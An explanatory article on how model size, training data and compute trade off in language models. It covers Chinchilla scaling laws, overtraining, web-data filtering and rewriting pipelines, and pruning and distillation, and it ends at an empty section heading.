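# Data filtering, model compression and small models as alternatives to scaling up AI training

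## How model size, data and training compute trade off

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next word. Chatbots and coding assistants are built on this ability. Language models have improved mostly because developers trained larger models on more text with more computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest training run on its list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations.

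This growth takes a great deal of money, chips and electricity, so it matters whether other methods could replace some of it. Developers can choose training text more carefully (data filtering). They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or shrink a finished model by deleting parts of it (pruning) or storing its numbers less precisely (quantization). It is still unclear whether these methods could let developers stop scaling up, or would make each unit of compute go further while the best models still need more of it.

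### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its size, N, is the number of parameters. Training text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and D is the number of tokens in training. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable.

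Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token, averaged over a lot of text. A loss of 2.0 means the true token typically got a probability of about one in seven.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and a simple formula gives it to good accuracy:

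C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two differed by 10% at most. A finished model only needs to process tokens, so running it takes about 2N operations per token. These figures are for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them N is the number of active ones.

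### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI lab DeepMind, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss due to limited size: even a perfectly trained model with N parameters can only represent so much. The third is the loss due to limited training, since the model has seen only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that come out of the fit. With the corrected values that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, published, the law reads

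L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about a fifth, and doubling the tokens does the same to the data term. Halving both terms takes about 7 times as many parameters and 7 times as many tokens, and so nearly 50 times the compute.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Some loss remains because text is not fully predictable. Many continuations are possible after "She opened the letter and", and even the best possible predictor, which gives each one its true probability, has some loss on average. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the "entropy of natural text". More training can't reduce E, but E differs between kinds of text (program code is more regular than conversation), so losses are only comparable on the same text divided into tokens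 in the same way.

The value of E is uncertain. The original fit gave 1.69 and the corrected one 1.82. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, couldn't estimate it from three model sizes. They also found that adding the size and data terms left an error about three times larger than a formula in which the larger term dominates. Their models had under a billion parameters and often saw the same text several times. Still, the sum is best read as a convenient approximation, and in their formula, whichever of model size or data is scarcer matters even more.

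### The Chinchilla result

For a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Loss is lowest at an intermediate split between model size and number of tokens, and training at that split is called compute-optimal.

Training compute C depends on the product of parameters N and tokens D, so raising either by one percent adds the same amount of compute. At the best split, both increases must therefore lower the loss equally, which under the scaling law means αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because α and β are nearly equal, parameters and tokens should grow in about the same proportion. A hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which keeps the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

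This overturned the advice of researchers at OpenAI, who had concluded in 2020 that, with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers therefore trained most large models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. One of these was DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Under the corrected law, limited size accounts for about 0.05 of Gopher's loss and limited data for 0.13; for Chinchilla, each accounts for about 0.08.

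Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways, one of which was flawed. The coefficients they published for their formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with their other two methods and with the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The new fit agrees with a ratio of around 20, so the flaw didn't affect the advice people took from the paper. However, Besiroglu and colleagues mention another group's finding that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality.

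### Why developers overtrain

Compute-optimal training minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but it does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A popular model may process trillions of tokens for its users. Each token takes 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, so a smaller model uses less compute on every token. Developers therefore overtrain, which means they train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests.

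In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated which model reaches a given loss with the least total compute, counting 6ND for training and 2N for each token in use. In one example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer reaches the same quality with 17% less total compute. The savings depend on predicting demand correctly before training starts.

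A worked example shows the price. The losses below come from the corrected law.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | FLOP per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^21 | 2.17 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| 7 billion | 15 trillion | about 2,100 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.03 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| 30 billion | 600 billion | 20 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.03 | 6.0 × 10^10 |
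| 72 billion | 1.45 trillion | 20 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.97 | 1.4 × 10^11 |

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes over a hundred times the compute of training it at the Chinchilla ratio. The resulting model matches a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model that took only a sixth of the training compute. However, the smaller model uses less than a quarter as much compute per token when it runs, so the savings offset its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use.

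A model's size also limits how far more text of the same kind can lower its loss. Under the scaling law, a 7-billion-parameter model could not get below a loss of 2.00 even with unlimited text, and the 72-billion-parameter model in the last row is already below that. Better data or a better training method could shift this limit, because either would change the constants in the law.

The second row probably overstates how well the small model performs. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at 10,000, a ratio only their smallest model reached, but more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary ratios predicts.

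Developers still overtrain heavily. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) describe their largest model, at 405 billion parameters, as roughly compute-optimal. They say they trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal because this gives better results for the same running cost. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Huang and colleagues collected data on 257 models and found that the median number of tokens per parameter for dense models was about 6,800 below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion.

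Some newer systems draw many answers to one problem and succeed if any of them is right. This also favors smaller models, which can make more attempts for the same money. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law that includes the number of attempts. With fixed budgets for training and use, the best model was much smaller than the Chinchilla rule would give and was trained on many more tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to models of under a billion parameters and fairly easy tasks, so its forecasts for large models are a long extrapolation.

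### Pretraining and post-training

The scaling law describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of general text. The pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check became central after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, according to *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of very small models.

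Applying 6ND to the pretraining text leaves out the compute used in post-training. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend, and this gap matters because much recent progress has come from post-training.

### The compute multiplier

Researchers measure the value of a better method by how much compute it saves. The compute multiplier is the training compute the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new method needs. If a standard recipe takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP to reach some loss and a recipe with better data takes 10^22, the multiplier is 3. The developer can reach the same loss with a third of the compute, or use the full 3 × 10^22 FLOP on the new recipe and get a better model. If the multiplier holds at that scale, the old recipe would need 9 × 10^22 FLOP to match that model.

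A multiplier may not hold at a different scale, with different data or against a different baseline, so it means little unless those are stated. Huang and colleagues measured the multiplier for one design change, in which the model's internal state at each token feeds into its processing of the next. On small models, with a budget equal to two passes of an ordinary model over the text, the multiplier ranged from 0.92 (a loss) when text was scarce to 1.9 when it was plentiful. These comparisons kept model size fixed. When the ordinary model was allowed to be about 1.2 times larger, it beat the new design at the same training compute, though it cost more to run.

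By this measure, overtraining makes training less efficient. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table needed six times as much training compute as the 30-billion-parameter model with equal performance, so its multiplier is about one sixth.

### What it means for a small model to match a large one

The multiplier compares two methods at equal performance, as does nearly every claim that a small model matches a large one. Performance can mean at least three things in these comparisons.

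Equal loss is the most strictly measured standard for comparing two models, and the narrowest. It means that the models predict the same text equally well on average, though they may get different parts of it wrong.

Two models have equal benchmark scores when they correctly answer the same share of a fixed set of test questions. Scores usually improve as loss falls. Sardana and colleagues found the two tightly correlated across their models, and in 59 of 71 comparisons by Huang and colleagues, the winner on loss was also the winner on benchmarks. But a developer can also raise a score directly by training on similar questions. In an experiment, Meta's Llama Team added the training questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to the last phase of pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on the held-out questions rose by 24%, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely gained.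 This closed part of the gap on that test, but it is weak evidence that the small model had become as good as the large one at mathematics in general. Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data for the released models.

Two models are equally useful if people can give either one the same work and get results of the same quality, including on tasks that no benchmark covers. This is what most users care about, and no single number measures it. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use, which makes efficiency gains look larger than they are. It guesses that the distortion is modest, because models generalise to some extent, but it has no precise estimate.

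## The view that better data can replace more compute

The Chinchilla law predicts loss from the number of training tokens, whatever they contain. A page of spam and a page of a physics textbook of the same length in tokens add equally to the token count D, and training on either takes the same compute. People who think better data can replace compute start from this fact. If a developer replaces the spam with more physics, the model learns more from the average token, and the same compute produces a better model.

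Suppose each well-chosen token is worth m ordinary ones. If enough good text exists, a model needs only D/m well-chosen tokens to reach the loss it would reach with D ordinary tokens, so its training compute also falls by a factor of m.

Ari Morcos, a former Meta researcher, is the best-known advocate of the view that better data can replace more compute. He argues that developers can also use better data to train a smaller model that costs less to run. Morcos now heads DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in its results. The company further curated RedPajama, a partly cleaned public training set, and trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on up to 180 billion tokens. The compute saved depends heavily on the quality of the data used for comparison. DatologyAI's models reached the same average accuracy on 15 benchmarks with 7.7 times less compute than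 models trained on the original RedPajama, and with 2.8 times less than models trained on DCLM, a much more heavily filtered public dataset.

People with nothing to sell have also found large gains from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) credit data with a 12-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025, in small training runs.

### How a web-filtering pipeline works

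Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, much of which is menus, adverts, product listings and spam. Commercial developers rarely publish how they clean it, so public knowledge comes from a few open projects. DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is a testbed that a large group of universities and companies released in 2024. Every participant gets the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, training recipes and 53 evaluations, so entries differ only in their choice of text. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, released FineWeb the same year. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes it as 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, with a 1.3-trillion-token subset of educational text called FineWeb-Edu.

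Both pipelines begin with a program called an extractor, which deletes menus, hidden elements and styling from each page's HTML code and keeps what looks like the main text. Dataset builders usually ran one extractor on every page, because models did about equally well with any of them. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same filters on the output of three common extractors and compared which pages survived. Only 39% of the pages survived with more than one extractor, according to The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*. Pooling all three outputs gave up to 71% more tokens with no loss on benchmarks, and 58% more after removing further duplicates. Some extractors also mangle tables or delete code. The choice of extractor changed scores by up to 10 percentage points on a test of questions about tables and by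 up to 3 on a programming test.

Simple rules then remove the worst pages. A typical set rejects a page if it is very short, if its average word is implausibly long, or if it repeats the same lines. According to *Pretraining data curation*, FineWeb's builders also blocked unwanted web addresses and sorted pages by language. Such rules take very little compute to run, but they were designed for ordinary prose, which mathematics and program code don't resemble. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each of three collections of technical web text (science and engineering, code, and mathematics), or about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. The developers had already selected this text by more careful methods.

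The web also contains many copies of the same text, and a model learns little from training on the same press release a thousand times. Hugging Face, which built FineWeb, used a method called MinHash to find near-copies. MinHash breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, converts each run to a number, and keeps a small sample of these numbers as a fingerprint. If the fingerprints of two documents mostly agree, the documents are probably near-copies, and one can be removed. When Hugging Face removed duplicates across all snapshots at once, very little of the oldest snapshots was left, and the text that remained was worse than the text that had been removed. Pages that nobody copied are often junk. Hugging Face therefore chose to remove duplicates only within each snapshot.

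The last step brings most of the gain. A quality classifier scores every remaining document, and the builder keeps only the highest-scoring ones. DCLM's classifier is fastText, a very small model that looks at little more than which words and word pairs occur. DCLM's builders trained it to distinguish about 200,000 examples of good explanations from about 200,000 ordinary web pages. The explanations came from a set of instructions with answers and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The builders then kept the 10% of documents that looked most like the explanations. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, grade some 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more.

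Filtering can remove most of a dataset. FineWeb-Edu contains under 9% of FineWeb's tokens. DCLM's own filtered dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the pool it came from.

The gains were large for such simple tools. With models of under 2 billion parameters, moving from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Guessing gives 25% on both. DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scores 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. Part of that difference is due to Meta's overtraining rather than the quality of DCLM's text.

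A classifier like this measures how closely text resembles the examples its developers chose. Both teams chose explanatory, school-like text, and the clearest gains came on exam questions. Such text may be what a developer wants, but it isn't necessarily better for every purpose, and benchmark scores overstate its general value. Hugging Face also ran most of its experiments at small scale, which *The FineWeb Datasets* lists as a limitation.

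A newer approach keeps more of the text and adjusts how often each part appears in training. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the pipeline of Marin, an open project that trains language models. The pipeline starts with 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 public datasets. It removes 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 14 billion tokens in documents that share a run of 13 words with a benchmark, then sorts the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. The Marin team trained just over a thousand small models on different mixtures of these groups and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture. Training can repeat the best groups many times and use mediocre text at a lower rate. The mediocre text stays in partly because a model in use will have to process plenty of messy text.

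### Why selection could beat a power law

All these methods are meant to make each token worth more by some factor. Sorscher, Geirhos, Morcos and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). Under a power law, each further improvement requires several times more data than the last. Cutting a model's error rate from 3% to 2% might take ten times the data. Sorscher and colleagues argued that a good enough rule for discarding examples could turn the power law into an exponential one, where a fixed number of extra examples cuts the error by a constant factor every time. Going from 3% to 2% would then take only a few more examples, if they were the right ones.

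A toy problem shows how this is possible. Suppose a learner must find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and each training example is a random point labeled "above" or "below". With P points, the closest ones on either side of the threshold are roughly 1/P apart, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/P, which is a power law. But only those two points narrow down the threshold, so the learner could discard the rest without increasing the error. If P doubles and the learner again keeps only the closest two points, the error roughly halves while the training set stays the same size.

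Sorscher and colleagues worked this out for the perceptron, one of the simplest learning machines. A perceptron multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels P random inputs, and a "student" has to recover the teacher's rule from them. The selection works as follows:

1. Train a trial student very briefly on all the data.
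2. Measure each example's margin, which is how far it lies on the correct side of the trial student's boundary. A large margin makes an example easy, and a small one makes it hard.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, the hardest ones, and discard the rest.
4. Train a new student fully on what remains.

Without selection, the student's error falls as 1/(P/N), the ordinary power law. If the fraction of examples kept, f, stays fixed while the pool grows, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, then returns to the same power law. Discarding, say, half of every dataset therefore doesn't permanently change how fast the error falls. To keep it falling exponentially, the developer has to discard a larger share each time the pool grows.

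At any point in training, many settings of the student's weights fit all the examples so far, and a new example is useful if it rules out a good part of them. Late in training, a random example usually falls far from the decision boundary, where the remaining settings all give the same answer, so it rules out almost none of them. Examples close to the boundary are still useful because the remaining settings give different answers there.

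Hard examples are the best choice only when data is plentiful. If the pool is small relative to the number of weights, the student does better with easy examples, which lie far from the boundary and fix its rough direction. Hard examples carry fine detail about the boundary's exact position. A student given only a few of them fits that detail before it has the direction, and does worse than one given a random selection. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an image-recognition network on parts of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Earlier researchers had recommended keeping the hard examples in every case, probably because they had always started from large datasets.

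This theory requires a pool of examples that keeps growing and a very good measure of their difficulty. In the toy problem, halving the error takes hardly any more training examples but twice as many candidates to choose from, so selection reduces training compute but not the amount of text that must be collected. In the cleanest version of the theory, the trial student used to measure difficulty already has the teacher's exact weights. In practice, difficulty has to be estimated. Sorscher and colleagues tried ten measures on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Most worked poorly, and the best ones needed a lot of compute and a label for every image. They then devised a measure that needed less compute and no labels, and it did about as well as the best.

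*Beyond neural scaling laws* also reports signs of faster-than-power-law improvement on three image datasets, including ImageNet. A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), disputes that this can continue, arguing that methods that rank examples by a score fail when they keep 30% of the data or less. Continuing to beat the power law requires keeping an ever smaller share of the data, so if the reply is right, these methods cannot sustain the faster improvement.

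DCLM and FineWeb-Edu keep far less than 30% of their data and still help, but they do a different job from selection rules for image collections. Collections like CIFAR-10 are clean, so a selection rule has to find which good examples are redundant, while a web filter mostly removes bad text. A difficulty score would work badly on web text because garbled pages are the hardest to predict, so a rule that kept the hardest documents would keep those pages. The success of web filters is good evidence for a multiplier, but it gives little support to the claim that selection can change the power law itself.

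### Adding data quality to the scaling law

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put the weaker claim into a formula. They add a quality parameter, Q, to the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Q ranges from just above 0 to 1. In the simplest definition, it is the share of the data that is free of corruption, so a dataset with 10% corrupted text has a Q of 0.9. When Q is 1, the text is clean and the formula reduces to the ordinary scaling law. As Q falls, the data term grows, as if the model had seen fewer tokens. The exponent γ measures how sensitive the loss is to quality.

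To fit the formula, they needed datasets of known quality, so they damaged good text by controlled amounts. They took 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens from C4, an older cleaned web dataset, and replaced half the tokens with random ones in between 0 and 50% of the samples. They trained a small language model in three separate runs for each combination of size and damage, for a total of 63 runs. They did another 63 runs for English-to-German translation, using a 133-million-parameter model and up to 2 million sentence pairs. In these runs, they damaged a sample by blanking out half its tokens.

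The loss followed the formula closely. For language modelling the fit gave β ≈ 0.40 and γ ≈ 0.40, and for translation β ≈ 0.25 and γ ≈ 0.17. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low values of γ that models tolerate moderate damage well, and that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than its quality. This is right for translation but doubtful for language modelling. In their formula, lowering Q has the same effect as multiplying the number of tokens by Q^(γ/β), so the effect depends on the ratio of the two exponents. For translation the ratio is about 0.7, and a dataset with half its samples damaged is worth about 62% of a clean one. For language modelling the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the same damage halves the effective number of tokens, which means the damaged documents added about nothing even though half their words were intact.

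A developer who deleted the damaged half would therefore reach the same loss with half the training compute, a multiplier of 2. As the dataset grows, the multiplier stays the same, but the reduction in loss from cleaner data gets smaller because the whole data term shrinks. By the fitted law, going from Q = 1 to Q = 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.13 with 1 billion tokens but by only 0.05 with 10 billion.

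The experiments differ greatly from real curation. They tested a very specific defect, random words in the middle of a sentence, and nobody knows what Q to assign to a celebrity gossip page or a dull but accurate manual. Subramanyam and colleagues write that better data allows smaller models, but they used only one model size for each task, so that conclusion comes from the form of the equation. In that equation, quality changes only the data term, so if the law is right, even perfect text can't lower the part of the loss that comes from a model being too small.

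### Textbooks and rewritten web pages

Filtering can only select from text that already exists. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft tried using a language model to write new training text. *Textbooks Are All You Need* describes the result, phi-1, a model for writing short programs. Its training set had about 7 billion tokens, of which 6 billion were program code from the web that a classifier had selected for educational value. The other 1 billion or so were textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers trained phi-1 on most of this data about eight times over. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks. StarCoder, an open model with 12 times as many parameters and about 20 times as many training tokens, counting repeats, solved 33.6%.

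Microsoft extended the method from code to general text, and the later phi models were among the strongest of their size when they came out.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens seen in training | Training compute (6ND) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 2023 | 1.3 billion | about 50 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 50.6% on HumanEval |
| phi-3-mini | 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 69% on MMLU |
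| phi-4 | 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 85% on MMLU |

Phi-3-mini roughly matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU and was small enough to run on a phone. Supporters of the data view saw this as the most striking demonstration so far. But Microsoft kept scaling after it had good data, raising the training compute of its phi models about two-thousandfold in a year and a half. The compute column also leaves out the compute used to train and run the models that wrote the textbooks. And exercises written to teach programming closely resemble the tasks in HumanEval, so critics suspected that the scores overstated the models' general ability.

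Training on text that a model writes from scratch carries a further risk, known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that if each generation of models trains only on the output of the one before, rare kinds of text disappear and the outputs grow more alike. This happens when synthetic text replaces real text, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that mixing in real data prevents it. Kang and colleagues (2025) found that synthetic textbook-style text harmed a model when it made up a large share of the training set, but rephrased web text did not.

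Rephrasing has a natural advantage here. The facts, names and opinions come from a real page, and the model changes only the wording. Su, Kong and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built *Nemotron-CC* (2024) largely on this idea. Their complaint about DCLM and FineWeb-Edu was that both throw away about 90% of the data at the classifier stage, which leaves too little text for training runs of 15 trillion tokens like Meta's. They took several measures to keep more:

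- They changed the extractor, which alone gave 28.6% more high-quality tokens.
- They combined several quality classifiers, since each one favours different pages and a page that any of them rates highly may be worth having.
- They switched off the simple rules for pages with high scores.
- They had a language model rewrite low-quality pages in clean prose, and turn high-quality pages into new forms such as questions with answers, which yields fresh text about the same facts.

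NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* describes a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. NVIDIA trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, and the model trained on the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained on DCLM. The full dataset only matched DCLM on MMLU but had four times as many unique real tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens from a mixture that included Nemotron-CC beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU, but its average lead over ten benchmarks was only half a point. Most of the advantage was on MMLU, an exam-like test of the kind that rewriting pages as questions and answers should help with most.

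Morcos's company released its own rewriting method, BeyondWeb, in 2025. It reported that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of BeyondWeb did better than an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, a public collection of synthetic textbooks and articles. The smaller model needs over 60% less compute to train, and a similar amount less each time it runs. The company also reported training 2.7 times faster than with the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. Both rival datasets were also synthetic, so if these figures hold up, the choice of rewriting method matters nearly as much as the decision to rewrite at all. However, the figures come from the company that sells the method, and the comparison includes no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

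### Replacing the pipeline with a language model

In all these pipelines, crude tools still determine which pages reach the classifier or the rewriting model. If an extractor deletes a table or a rule rejects a page of equations, no later step can recover the lost content. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the extraction rules and the filters with a language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a plain-English description of useful training text. It either turns the page into clean text that fits the description or discards the page.

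From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. The text was also better, although keeping more tokens usually means accepting worse text. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on it and tested them on two suites of evaluations. They did better than models trained on either of the older datasets, with up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte. Bits per byte is a form of loss that divides the model's prediction error by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, so the way a model splits text into tokens doesn't affect the result.

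A likely reason for getting both at once is that a language model can edit a document, while a filter can only keep or reject it. A forum page may have one excellent answer among signatures, adverts and arguments. DCLM's classifier scores the whole page and probably rejects it, whereas a language model can copy out the answer and drop the rest.

The 12.9% is hard to convert into a compute multiplier. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters would need about thirty times the compute to lower its loss by that much. The real multiplier may well be much smaller, because 12.9% is the largest gain in the set of comparisons, and a score on an evaluation suite improves when the training text resembles the evaluations more closely, even if the model predicts other text no better. Whoever writes the English description can directly control that resemblance.

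The obvious objection to the method is that a developer could use more compute to choose the data than to train on it. At 2 operations per parameter per token, just reading DCLM's pool of 240 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10^24 operations, about six times the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Writing out the clean text would take more compute, as would reading raw HTML, which is much longer than the text inside it.

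Liang proposes distilling the language model into a cascade of three much smaller ones: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters (the transformer is the standard design for language models), and a 68-million-parameter version of BERT, an older kind of model that reads text but doesn't generate it. The model that needs the least compute processes all the text and decides the easy cases, which leaves less for the other two to process. Even running the largest of the three on the whole pool would take less than a hundredth of the compute that the 8-billion-parameter model needs.

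The cascade agrees with the language model on whether to keep or discard 94.6% of pages. Its data lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1% for the models with 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, even though an imitation might be expected to give slightly worse data. This may be because the cascade uses less compute per page, so it can process far more pages and supply more fresh text of the same standard.

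*ReScraper* (2026) similarly uses one small model to both extract and clean the text, and its experiments show why the supply of text matters. The model produced 7.44 billion unique tokens from the share of the DCLM pool that it used, so a training run of 55.9 billion tokens had to go through the same text more than seven times. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, which would be enough for a run as long as Llama 3's without repetition. The largest model in Liang's own tests, however, had 2.9 billion parameters.

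## The view that large models can be shrunk once they are trained

Better training text does not reduce the loss that comes from a model being too small, which is a separate term in the scaling law. In a second group of methods, developers first train a large model and then transfer its abilities to a smaller version that takes less compute to run. On this view, they need the large model only once, and the smaller version can handle nearly all later use.

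Shrinking a trained model could work for two reasons. A small model may learn more from a large model than from web text, because the large model can supply richer examples. Large networks also contain many parts that contribute little to their output, and developers can delete those parts or store them less precisely.

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) applied the idea to whole model families in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. Companies usually train each size in a family from scratch, but the researchers proposed training only the largest and deriving the others from it. Developers also use the approach to transfer a single skill from one model to another. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, answered in Thai when asked for Lao. Together AI, which sells this kind of training, reports in *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* that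 the model learned Lao translation from Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a leading open model, and reached 93% of its score while keeping its Thai.

### Distillation on probabilities

In ordinary pretraining, the model learns from the one word that actually came next. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every word in the vocabulary. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for one token as

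L = −τ² Σ p(a) log q(a)

The sum runs over all words a in the vocabulary, where p(a) is the teacher's probability for a word and q(a) is the student's. Each network computes a raw score z(a) for every word, called a logit, and makes the word's probability proportional to exp(z(a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, these are the model's normal probabilities.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the training text reads "She took her sick cat to the vet". Two student models both give "cat" a probability of 70%.

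| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| dog | 29% | 29% | 1% |
| lawnmower | 1% | 1% | 29% |
| Ordinary loss | | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Distillation loss at τ = 1 | | 0.65 | 1.60 |

The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of "cat", so it is the same for both students. The distillation loss is as low as possible for student A, which matches the teacher, but much higher for student B, which rates lawnmowers as more likely than dogs. Student B would eventually learn from ordinary text that dogs are more likely, but only through many other sentences about vets. Researchers call the information in the teacher's probabilities for the wrong words "dark knowledge".

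A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At τ = 2, the teacher's 70, 29 and 1% become about 57, 36 and 7%, so the student gets a stronger signal about unlikely words. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller adjustments that a high temperature produces. The extra signal doesn't seem to help in language models. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and got the best students at τ = 1. Mixing in the ordinary loss made no significant difference.

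They also found that a better teacher can produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. As the teacher improved, its predictions became harder for the student to match, and past some point the student got worse. A developer who wants a very small model therefore can't simply pick the strongest teacher available.

This form of distillation is also awkward in practice. The simple version requires a teacher and a student that split text into the same tokens. It also requires the teacher's full probabilities, which companies selling access to a closed model rarely provide and which take up a lot of storage. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, one training token needs about 257 kilobytes and a trillion tokens would need over 250,000 terabytes. Developers instead run the teacher during the student's training or save only some of the probabilities.

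### Distillation on written answers

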